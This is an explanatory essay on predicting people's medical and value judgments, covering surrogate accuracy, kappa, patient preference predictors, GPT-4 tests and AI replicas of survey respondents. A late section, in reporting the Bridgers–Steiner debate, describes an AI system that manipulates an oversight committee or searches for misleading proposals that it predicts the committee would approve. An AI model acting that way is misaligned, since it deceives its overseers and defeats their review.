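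Doctors seem to predict patients' choices less accurately than surrogates do. Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies with this result. Sviri and colleagues describe a study in which the end-of-life care orders in hospital records matched what patients said they wanted only 30.2% of the time. That figure reflects poor record-keeping as well as poor knowledge, since a doctor may know what a patient wants and never write it down.

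Accuracy is similar in more recent work. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of how well surrogates understand the wishes of people who have or might develop dementia. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies reported between 64% and 75%.

Accuracy depends partly on how precise the prediction has to be. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had also taken part. Respondents rated, on a four-point scale, how important each of 11 aspects of dying, such as being free of pain, was to their partner. On average, their ratings exactly matched their partner's own for 5.1 of the 11 aspects, or 46%. When a match only required both ratings to be on the same side of the scale, "important" or "not important", the average was 8.6,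 or 78%.

More than 80% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. People who said "very well" were slightly more accurate than people who said they knew little, matching about 0.7 more of the 11 ratings exactly. But even among people who thought they knew their partner's wishes, 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner.

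### Whether talking helps

Some studies have found that talking about treatment helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values with a member of the research team predicted the patient's choices more accurately than surrogates who had not. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, surrogates had 1.9 times the odds of being right if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean being right about 74% of the time.

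However, a study of 2,750 couples found that when people had discussed their wishes, their partners were less often unsure of the answer but no less often wrong. This may be because the conversations were different. A surrogate in the 1997 study heard the patient explain what mattered and then took the test, while many couples may remember only a remark such as "don't let me end up like that", made after a funeral years ago. Also, the families in the 300-pair study who had talked had chosen to do so, and they may already have understood each other better than the families who had not.

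Surrogates may also need to know more about the illness. In a very small study, all eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The surrogates had only three kinds of care to choose from, which made the task easier than most.

### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

When most patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the particular patient. So 68% accuracy doesn't by itself show that relatives know what the patient wants, even though random guessing would be right only half the time on a yes-or-no question.

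Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study that shares its main title with the 2006 review, interviewed 200 patients in an American emergency department and the people who had come with them. None of the patients was there for a stroke. In one scenario, they had to imagine having one and choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment:

| | Patient chose the drug | Patient refused it |
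|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chose the drug | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refused it | 4 | 1 |

The two agreed in 192 of 200 pairs, or 96%. But patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time. If the researchers had shuffled the surrogates and paired each with a stranger, they would have expected this much agreement:

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951

So chance alone would give 95.1% agreement, and kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Only five patients refused the drug, and their surrogates correctly predicted one of those refusals. With so few refusals, kappa is very imprecise. It would have been about 0.35 if surrogates had predicted one more correctly.

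Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here and prefer a measure called AC1, which counts little of the agreement as chance when nearly everyone gives the same answer. By that measure, agreement was 0.96. If doctors want to know how often they will give the right treatment by listening to surrogates, 96% is a fair answer. Kappa is the better guide to whether a surrogate can tell them that a particular patient is different, since doctors could achieve the 96% without asking anyone, by giving the drug to every patient.

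The surrogates did no better in the other three scenarios. In the second, patients chose between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot. In the last two, they chose between the drug and joining a trial of an experimental treatment. One trial assigned patients to treatments in fixed proportions, and the other was "adaptive", which means that it would send more patients to whichever treatment was doing better. The third column shows how often a person would have been right by giving the patients' more common answer every time:

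| Choice | Surrogate matched patient | Same guess every time | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or ordinary trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the surrogates, because nobody could have known beforehand that 58% of patients would want to join the adaptive trial. Still, they did about as well as chance on that question, though they rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10.

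The Swiss survey shows the same problem on a question where the common answer was easy to guess. The question was about giving up life-prolonging treatment after an accident, stroke or heart attack if the patient was unlikely ever to regain the capacity to decide. Although 94.6% of people would want to give it up, only 81.3% of respondents answered correctly for their partner. Another 8.4% were wrong, and the rest had no idea. Even excluding those who had no idea, about 91% of answers were correct, so respondents would have done better by always predicting that their partner would refuse.

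### A rule about the average American

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether doctors could replace a relative's guess with a general rule. They called this a *population-based treatment indicator*, which predicts what a patient wants from what similar people want. Their first version used surveys of the American public. One found that 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many people would accept treatment for even a 1% chance of a life they found acceptable. The researchers turned these results into a rule:

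- Predict that the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards.
- Otherwise, predict that they don't want it.

They applied the rule to scenarios from the surrogate studies. If it predicted refusal in a scenario where 80% of patients refused, it scored 80%. Across these scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The rule used no information about the patients, not even their age or religion.

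Both figures are well above the 68% in the full review because the researchers could use only scenarios that involved life-saving treatment and a condition the public surveys had covered. These scenarios were mostly about familiar situations, such as the patient's current health or a coma, and were probably easier for surrogates too. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to treat a phrase such as "unlikely to recover" as falling below the 1% threshold.

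Equal accuracy does not mean that the rule and the relatives are right about the same patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal gets 80 right. Surrogates could also get 80 right by recognising 68 of the refusals and 12 of the 20 people who want treatment:

| | Rule | Surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and correctly predicted | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
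| Wanted treatment and correctly predicted | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Total correct | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.42 |

The surrogates in this example know a good deal about the patients. Doctors who relied on the rule would let 20 people die who wanted to live, while doctors who relied on the surrogates would let only 8 die against their wishes but would treat 12 who had wanted to refuse. Many people would prefer the surrogates' mistakes, since doctors can usually stop a treatment later. The published averages don't show whether real surrogates have this kind of knowledge. The stroke study suggests that they often don't, since surrogates there recognised only 2 of the 19 patients who wanted the clot removed.

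The rule was also a first attempt, and Shalowitz and colleagues expected it to improve with data on how preferences vary with age, religion and other characteristics. They saw less room for improvement in surrogates, because the two most popular remedies, having patients choose their surrogate and talk to them, had not raised accuracy in the studies they reviewed. Researchers have since proposed using AI to predict preferences from patients' characteristics.

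### How accurate anyone could be

Even someone who knew a patient perfectly would not always predict their answers, because patients don't always give the same answer themselves. Suppose a patient has a settled preference on a yes-or-no question and states it correctly with probability q, at least one half. Errors on different occasions are independent. If researchers ask twice, the answers match when both are right or both are wrong. The chance of a match, r, is therefore:

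r = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving this for q gives:

q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

A surrogate who always predicts the patient's real preference will still mismatch the recorded answer when the patient answers in error. Nobody can do better, because nobody can predict which answers will be errors. The best possible accuracy is about 89% if patients repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, and about 72% if they repeat 60%.

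The formula assumes that every answer is equally unreliable. In practice, patients are probably certain about some questions and undecided about others, which lowers the limit. In the extreme case, they always give the same answer to some questions and in effect toss a coin for the rest. If 60% of the answers are fixed and 40% are coin tosses, patients will repeat 80% of their answers. A perfect surrogate will get all of the fixed answers right and half of the coin tosses, which is also 80%. The true limit lies somewhere between the two cases:

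| Answers patients repeat (r) | Limit if all answers are equally unreliable | Limit if some are fixed and the rest are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

The bioethicist Scott Kim has argued that patients' answers are only about 60% to 80% reliable, and that this limits how well researchers can validate any method of predicting them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* discusses his suggestion that surrogates may already be as accurate as anyone can be.

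Kim is right that surrogates' accuracy has a limit, but 60% to 80% is too wide a range to show whether they have reached it. If patients repeat 60% of their answers, the limit is between 60% and 72%, and surrogates who are right 68% of the time may have little room to improve. If patients repeat 80%, surrogates are 12 to 21 points below the limit. The patients with advanced cancer described earlier repeated 81% of their answers after a month, which suggests that surrogates could improve, although those patients were answering different questions.

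The Swiss survey is stronger evidence, at least for one question. If partners had always predicted that the patient would refuse life-prolonging treatment, they would have been right much more often, so they can't have reached the limit. To find out how often surrogates fall short of the limit, researchers could ask patients the same questions twice within a few days and ask surrogates to predict the answers. Each study would then have its own limit to compare with its surrogates' accuracy.

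All this changes if patients answer inconsistently because their preferences have changed. Suppose they always state their current preferences correctly, but 20% of those preferences change over a year. A surrogate who predicts on the same day the patient answers could then be right 100% of the time. But if researchers compared today's predictions with answers from a year ago, a perfect surrogate would score only 80%, because the other 20% of the answers would be outdated. Researchers should therefore estimate the limit for a same-day test by repeating questions within days.

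Surrogates' 68% accuracy is lower than the share of answers that patients repeated in the stability studies described earlier, which was between 76% and 86%, even after six years. The questions and people were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that when patients have already answered a question, their old answer is usually a better guide than a relative's prediction. A relative is more useful when the patient never answered it. A perfect surrogate, who always knew the patient's current preference, would do better than an old directive. If evenly spread noise makes patients repeat only 80% of their answers, an earlier answer predicts the next one 80% of the time and a perfect surrogate does so 89% of the time, because the earlier answer may itself have been an error. If the patient's preference has changed, a relative who has noticed can report the new one.

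### Why relatives get it wrong

A surrogate who doesn't know what the patient would want may assume that the patient shares their own preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, tested this with 153 people in relationships. Participants imagined having a life-threatening illness and being offered a burdensome treatment that might restore their health. If it failed, they would be confined to bed in one scenario and unaware of their surroundings in the other. The chance of success fell from 90% to 10% in steps of 10 percentage points, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. They answered once for themselves, once as they thought their partner would, and once as if deciding for their partner.

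On average, people predicted that their partner would stop accepting the treatment at almost the same point as they would. The difference was about 2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The researchers did not question the partners, so some of these predictions may have been right, since couples often share a religion, a doctor and the experience of caring for the same dying parents.

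*Projection*, as psychologists call it, can be quite accurate even between strangers. If 80% of people would refuse a treatment, and every surrogate predicts their own choice for a stranger, this is how often they will be right:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This matches the 68% in the review only by coincidence, because the split between patients varied by scenario. But surrogates can reach that accuracy without knowing anything about the patient. Mistakes are most likely when the surrogate holds an unusual view. A surrogate in the minority who want treatment will be wrong for 80% of the people they might have to decide for, compared with 20% for a surrogate who would refuse it.

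Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, also suspected that surrogates rely on a shared background instead of knowledge of the particular patient. They wondered whether relatives might predict a patient's whole outlook better than individual treatment choices. They tested this in 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children, using a ranking of 47 statements about the end of life, and concluded that relatives predicted the patient's outlook poorly too.

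The other main reason for mistakes is that people knowingly depart from their own prediction to give the patient a better chance of living. In a study by Batteux and colleagues, people deciding for their partner accepted the treatment at a chance of success about 5 points lower than they thought their partner would accept, and about 7 points lower than they would accept for themselves. People who had discussed such situations with their partner felt they knew their partner's wishes better, but were no more likely to follow their own prediction.

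The experiment built on the same researchers' 2018 interviews with 12 older couples, published in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020). These people also accepted more treatment for their partner than for themselves. Nearly all said they had tried to do what their partner would want. When they weren't sure, they thought about what they would choose for themselves, what would be best for their partner, and sometimes what they could bear. Their decisions matched their partner's own choices least well when the treatment might leave the partner bedbound or unaware, and better when the only risk was that the treatment would fail and the partner would die.

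Some experienced surrogates reject substituted judgment. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 said they had decided according to the patient's best interests and would have no use for a prediction. Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, reports a study in which surrogates gave more weight to what they thought was best for the patient than to the patient's preferences, and some assumed the two were the same.

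This matters for improving surrogates' decisions. If the daughter of the patient with heart failure wrongly thinks the patient would refuse a few days on a ventilator, better information could change her answer. If she is sure the patient would refuse but agrees to the ventilator anyway because she can't bear to lose a parent, more information won't help. The standard experiment may miss this second problem, because surrogates only predict the patient's choice and don't make the decision themselves. Real decisions could therefore match patients' wishes less than 68% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues add that grief, stress and complicated medical facts may make surrogates less accurate at the bedside.

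### Patients who want to leave room for discretion

A chapter summarised by the American Bar Foundation (2014) compares these experiments to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guessed each other's answers. It criticises them for assuming that patients' preferences are knowable, that surrogates have good information and that "time stands still". Real surrogates see how the patient responds to treatment and can question the doctors over days or weeks.

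In the experiments, a surrogate is also scored as correct for predicting a patient's mistakes. Suppose a woman says she would refuse dialysis because life on it would be unbearable, and her husband predicts this correctly. If she has overestimated how bad dialysis is, as healthy people tend to, his prediction repeats her error. Under the informed standard, a husband who said she would probably get used to it might be closer to the truth, but he would be scored as wrong.

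Many patients don't want their relatives to follow their earlier answers exactly. In *Micromanaging Death*, Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005) interviewed 337 outpatients aged 65 or older and their chosen surrogates. Very few patients wanted to write down specific treatment choices and have others follow them without exception. Most wanted to express general values and goals, and to give their surrogate some leeway to depart from their stated wishes.

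People may say this without thinking about how a relative might use that freedom. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, tested whether people still want to give relatives this freedom after thinking carefully about it. They asked 503 people aged 50 and over whether they would want to take part in four kinds of medical research if they developed dementia, and whether they would let a close relative override that choice. Depending on the type of research, 57% to 71% would allow some or complete leeway. The researchers then invited a random subset of the participants to a day of expert talks and small-group discussion. Afterwards, this group's willingness to give leeway held steady or increased.

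Far fewer people, 9% to 16%, would give complete leeway. People were also more willing to let a relative protect them than expose them to risk. Of those who wanted to take part in the research, 74% to 81% would let a relative keep them out, but only 36% to 43% of those who did not want to take part would let a relative enrol them. The questions were about research, where a relative's refusal usually does the patient little harm, so the answers may not apply to a decision about a ventilator.

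Other patients want to give their families much less discretion. In *Using a self-directed workbook to support advance care planning*, 48% of 44 care-home residents wanted their family to follow their directives exactly, 23% were comfortable with departures, and 20% were unsure. The sample is small, but these residents were closer to the decisions than most survey respondents.

These results weaken the case for judging surrogates by accuracy alone. If a patient has told her son to use his own judgment, he may respect her wishes by choosing something she would not have chosen. But accuracy still matters to patients who allow no leeway, who made up 29% to 43% of the people in Kim's survey. It also matters to many who allow some leeway, since they may expect a relative to depart from their stated wishes only for a good reason.

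Relatives can also misjudge how much leeway a patient wants them to have. Hawkins and colleagues found that patients differed widely in how they wanted others to make decisions for them, and that surrogates often misunderstood these wishes. On average, patients wanted to give their surrogates more leeway than the surrogates thought appropriate. A daughter might therefore insist on following her parent's earlier refusal of a treatment, even though the parent would have been happy for her to reconsider it.

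## Whether AI can predict the judgment a person would give

A relative may guess wrong because they never heard the patient talk about illness, but an AI model could read every email the patient ever sent. If the model could predict from those emails what the patient with heart failure would say about a few days on a ventilator, the doctors would not need a document that covers the case. AI developers similarly hope that a model could infer from their stored judgments what people would say about a new case, so that the stored judgments would not have to cover it.

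### From a survey to a copy of the patient

Medical researchers first tried to predict patients' choices with surveys. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule based on what most Americans want was about as accurate as patients' relatives. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler designed a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the capacity to decide, the model would estimate from the patient's characteristics how likely they were to want a treatment.

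Some critics think that predicting a patient's choice from what similar people choose fails to respect the patient. If a model predicts that a man would refuse a ventilator because most widowers in their eighties do, it relies on a fact that he might never have counted as a reason. The prediction will also be wrong if his wishes differ from theirs.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues published in 2024, opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Even if most young women would refuse further tube feeding, S might have been an exception. To find out, Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. This is a language model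 that developers *fine-tune*, or train further, on text by or about one person. The text could include:

- emails, social media posts, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and records of earlier treatment decisions
- the person's answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- their choices in a test, perhaps in the form of a game, that makes them trade one thing they value against another
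- answers from relatives and friends, most likely collected after the person has lost capacity.

Developers could give some of this text more weight, for example by training the model on a medical questionnaire many times and on a shopping history only once. The P4 should predict which treatment S would want, and also how she would want others to make the decision and how certain she would be.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a model trained on a patient's writing is unnecessary if that writing contains something relevant and unhelpful if it doesn't. Suppose the patient with heart failure once wrote in an email, "I don't want to go like my uncle, months on that machine." The doctors would learn more from the email than from a model's prediction, because they could see when the patient wrote it, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If the patient wrote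 nothing relevant, the model will still give an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style, but based on patterns in its original training data. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for relevant passages and show them to the family word for word.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical personalised patient preference predictor (P4) that cites an email from a man named John. In it, John said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. A prediction based on such a clear statement is convincing, because the email gives doctors the reason behind the refusal, which they would otherwise lack. But a hundred passing remarks about pain, hospitals and independence might each prove little and still prove a good deal together, and a daughter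 reading them at the hospital may not weigh them well. A model might, and it could also point to the remarks behind its prediction. Experiments are needed to show whether models really combine weak evidence better than relatives do.

### What the tests have found

When Earp and colleagues wrote this, they had not yet completed or formally tested a detailed P4. The closest thing to a test with real people is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and colleagues. It used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. Three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were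 more accurate than the participants' partners.

Other researchers have tested language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 how each of 50 cancer patients had made 28 treatment choices and asked it to predict 20 more. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), the same team had GPT-4 predict which of two kidneys a transplant patient would choose. Both studies used synthetic patients, which the researchers generated from real patients' answers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a web page about a P4 under development in Singapore, reports a result from an early prototype.

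| Whose choices | What the model predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Whether they would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| 50 synthetic cancer patients | Which of two treatments they would choose | 70.5% |
| 605 synthetic kidney patients | Which of two kidneys they would choose | 75.5% from one earlier choice, 80.0% from five |
| Users of the Singapore prototype | Not stated | 86.7% "agreement" |

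The strength of the Swiss result depends on how evenly people were divided about resuscitation. Predicting more accurately than the partners is a fairly weak test, since relatives sometimes do worse than someone who makes the same guess every time. But the result is more credible because it came from researchers who had doubted the idea.

The synthetic patients were probably easier to predict than real ones, because a patient generated by a formula never gets tired or changes their mind between questions. It is also unclear how much GPT-4's predictions depended on each patient's earlier choices. With the kidney patients, it was right 75.5% of the time when given one earlier choice, and four more choices added only 4.5 percentage points. Much of its accuracy may have come from predicting what nearly anyone would choose, such as a kidney that works for longer. Testing it without any earlier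 choices would show how much. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

The highest figure in the table, 86.7%, is the least informative because NUS Medicine doesn't say how many people took part or how it measured agreement, and it is reporting on its own product. Its page cites *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), in which 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios. The figure may come from this small study, since 86.7% is 13 out of 15, or 65 out of 75. If the participants saw the agent's suggestion before they agreed with it, the figure would partly measure how persuasive the agent was.

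Nine of the 15 also changed at least one of their stated preferences while training the agent. One participant came to see resuscitation as a burdensome way of prolonging life and, after a scenario about it, sharply lowered two settings for trade-offs involving pain and cost. Training the agent seems to have helped people think about what they wanted, which is useful, but an agent trained on the first round could have been wrong by the fifth.

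None of these tests used real decisions by patients who lost capacity and later recovered.

### Checking predictions against patients who recover

*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a news report, describes such a test being prepared by a researcher named Ahmad, using patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The models base their predictions on injury severity, medical history, earlier medical choices and demographic facts, and the eventual aim is for them to be right about two thirds of the time. Ahmad was still working out the concept when the report appeared, and acknowledged that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it.

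Checking predictions only against the answers of patients who recover could make a poor model look good. Suppose a model predicts that all of 100 unconscious patients would want treatment, and the doctors treat them all. Sixty recover, and 54 of those say that they wanted it, so the model scores 90%. But if only half of the 40 who died would have wanted the treatment, the model was right about 74 of the 100 patients. The survivors also know that the treatment worked, and someone who would have refused it because it was unlikely to work may be glad afterwards that they were treated.

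Earp and colleagues add that a serious illness can change people so much that they answer differently after recovery than they would have before. They suggest studying people known to be close to losing capacity. For example, researchers could ask patients awaiting major heart surgery what they would want if they had complications, have a model predict the answers from older data, and ask the patients again after they recover. If a patient's two answers differed, the researchers would at least know that the patient had changed and not blame the model.

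Hospital records can also give a misleading picture of why people choose as they do. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust. A Black patient may have declined to sign one for fear that the staff would then neglect them. A model trained on the records could correctly predict that the patient wouldn't sign, and the family might take this to mean that the patient wanted every possible treatment.

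Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor by 2025, 18 years after the first proposal. They attribute this to the predictors' design rather than to accuracy or ethics. They see the predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives that produce a few general preferences and apply them in every ward and at every stage of an illness. A P4 that concluded "no ventilator" would give the heart failure patient's doctors no more guidance than the written refusal did.

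### Replicas of survey respondents

The most striking evidence that AI can predict individuals comes from outside medicine. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) built AI replicas of 1,052 people. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours about topics like their childhood, career and political views. A language model then read the transcript and predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes.

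People don't answer such surveys in the same way every time, so Park and colleagues had the participants repeat the survey two weeks later and scored the replicas against that:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the replica matched / share of answers the person repeated

The replicas scored about 85%. This score is the share of people's answers that the replicas matched, divided by the share that people repeated when asked again. Dividing by the repeat rate is a reasonable way to avoid blaming a replica for a person's own inconsistency, but the result is easy to mistake for the share of answers matched. A score of 85% would mean the replicas matched 68% of answers if people repeated 80% of theirs, but only 51% if people repeated 60%.

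*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains the measure correctly, but argues that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. The 85% is normalised by how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the surrogates' 68% is a raw figure. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the replicas' raw figure would be 68% too. Marchegiani, who argues against the P4, also treats the normalised score as the share of correct answers.

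A prediction can also score above 100%. When random errors lead people to repeat only 80% of their answers to yes-or-no questions, someone who always knew people's real preferences could match up to 89% of the answers, a normalised accuracy of 111%. A replica can get a high score without any knowledge of the person. If 75% of people give the same answer to a question and people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a replica that always gives the most common answer scores 94%.

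Marchegiani has a separate reason for doubting that this result supports the P4. The replicas were given the whole interview when they answered, while a P4 would have to be fine-tuned on years of emails, which she expects to be less accurate. She may be right about fine-tuning, but developers could instead use a search tool like hers to find the relevant passages and give those to the model.

### Unfamiliar cases and close calls

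Most of the questions in these tests resembled material the model already had. Judgments given in advance are least likely to cover unfamiliar cases, where reward models are also especially uncertain. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging over many raters makes this worse, because the model can't distinguish questions on which everyone agrees from those on which people are split.

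In her example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the usual rule for reward models, the direct answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, higher. It would get the same score if every rater were torn and chose it six times out of ten. Training then turns this slight majority into something close to unanimity. If the original model gave both kinds of answer equally often, the best it can do under the standard training objective is to give the direct one with odds of:

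exp(0.405 / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β = 0.1, the odds are nearly 60 to 1 in favor of the direct answer, so the trained model gives it about 98% of the time. The 40% who wanted caveats almost never get them, and readers can't tell from the answer that people disagreed.

Close calls seem harder to predict even when the subject is familiar. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how language models and doctors prioritized preventive services. The models matched the doctors' consensus in 197 of 210 cases (94%) where it was very strong, but agreement was consistently low where it was only moderate. The models' rankings were also further from the doctors' for short visits, when doctors have to leave more out. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices better when the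 two treatments differed more clearly.

Models' lower accuracy on hard trade-offs is partly unavoidable, because people disagree about them. If doctors are split 60 to 40, even a perfect model can't match a randomly chosen doctor more than 60% of the time. To show that models do worse on these questions than they need to, researchers would have to compare each score with the best possible score for that question. Whatever the cause, people who rely on the predictions get the least information on the questions where guidance would help most.

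A model could at least warn people about such questions. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models predict fairly well how much people's answers vary, particularly when researchers ask them for the spread of answers, but are poor at estimating their own errors. With the synthetic kidney patients, GPT-4's average confidence after one earlier choice was about 76%, close to its actual accuracy of about 75.5%. These averages don't show whether GPT-4 was less confident when it was wrong, since a model that reported 76% every time would have the same average confidence.

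These errors could harm people with unusual views the most. Starke and Jox worried that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) offers some evidence for this, describing simulated political debates in which models playing a character drifted towards their own default positions. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the personal data counts, and that only testing will show how well this works. Tests should report results separately for people with minority views, because a model that defaults to the common view can still score well on average.

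### Predicting what a committee would decide

Better models will presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is less clear whether they could ever remove the need to ask people. Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI to become good at predicting the right behaviour in many unfamiliar situations, but they doubt that it will work out what people want in completely new ones unless someone asks them. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in this question because it sells AI models, although more human involvement would, if anything, add to its costs.

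When the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner disagreed, Bridgers replied that people often misjudge what their own values imply, especially in a hurry. She claimed that an action fits human values only if people would endorse it under good conditions, so people have to confirm it in some way. They might answer and discuss a series of questions, let an AI system draft a set of principles from their answers, and then criticise the draft. The system could also challenge criticisms that contradict what they said before.

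Steiner agrees that people are the source of information about human values. But a committee that reviews an AI system's proposals is also a physical system, so a model that predicts physical systems well enough could predict its verdict. If the prediction is right, the committee doesn't need to meet. Steiner thinks a real meeting could even be riskier, because the AI system could manipulate the people in it. He also doubts that deliberation leads people towards one correct answer, since their conclusions can depend on what they happen to read and how someone frames the arguments.

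Bridgers's definition doesn't show that we have to ask people for their judgments. For example, whether a joke amuses someone depends entirely on that person, but an old friend can often predict it. Steiner's argument works only if the prediction is accurate, and in a completely new situation the person has not yet given a judgment to check it against.

Developers could get some evidence of how well a model predicts judgments in new kinds of situations by holding back whole subjects. They might train it on a committee's verdicts about medicine and finance, have it predict the verdicts on policing, and then ask the committee. If the model predicted all 300 verdicts correctly in a test on familiar kinds of cases, they could be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases was below 1%. But for new kinds of situations, each subject counts as roughly one trial, however many questions it contains,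 because a single flaw in the model could make all its predictions about policing wrong. After 20 successes in 20 new subjects, developers could be 95% confident only that the model would fail on less than 14% of new subjects. That estimate also assumes that the next new subject resembles the ones that someone thought to test.

That might be enough for decisions that people can reverse. It is thin support for one that they can't.

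Sometimes there may also be no verdict to predict. The council that banned vehicles from its park had never decided how much quiet it would give up for children with toy cars. If its decision would depend on who spoke first at the meeting, even a perfect model could predict only the odds of each outcome. An imperfect model might predict a consensus, since groups of AI agents in simulated debates converge more than groups of people do.

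Predicting the committee's judgment doesn't remove the danger of manipulation either. If a misleading proposal would fool the real committee, an accurate model will predict approval. A system that searches thousands of proposals for one the model predicts the committee would approve may well find misleading ones, and can do so without anyone noticing. A real committee would see only a few proposals, and its members could ask questions.

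### Whether a correct prediction can replace a choice

Critics of preference predictors think that predicting a patient's decision, even with certainty, is no substitute for the patient making it. Similarly, if a model could predict with certainty that a woman would accept a marriage proposal, she still wouldn't be married until she had said yes. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A more accurate model helps answer the question but can't support the moral claim.

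The usual reply is that an unconscious patient can't choose, so the only alternative to a model's prediction is another person's prediction. This reply works well when that person is a relative selected by law as the default, but less well when the patient appointed an agent, because the agent's decision has the authority of the patient's earlier choice even if the agent predicts badly.

Some critics say that a machine can't respect a patient because it can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold machines to a higher standard than people. A son may correctly remember that his father would refuse dialysis but not know why, and nobody thinks it disrespectful to rely on the son.

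People may also care how a prediction about them is made. A woman might not want doctors to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even correctly. Earp and colleagues would let people choose beforehand which data a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) may use, or refuse to have one. Someone who agreed to its use would have delegated the decision, much as someone does by appointing an agent.

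Families may not accept a predictor of patients' preferences unless they control how it is used. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor if it made them more accurate. But they tended to think that surrogates should decide how to use it, whatever the patient preferred, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients seem to care less about their family's involvement. In one survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only about 22% still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

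People may give a prediction more weight than it deserves. Language models sound confident even without good evidence, and a family under strain may find it hard to question a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues therefore want the P4 to advise families and doctors and to show how uncertain its predictions are.

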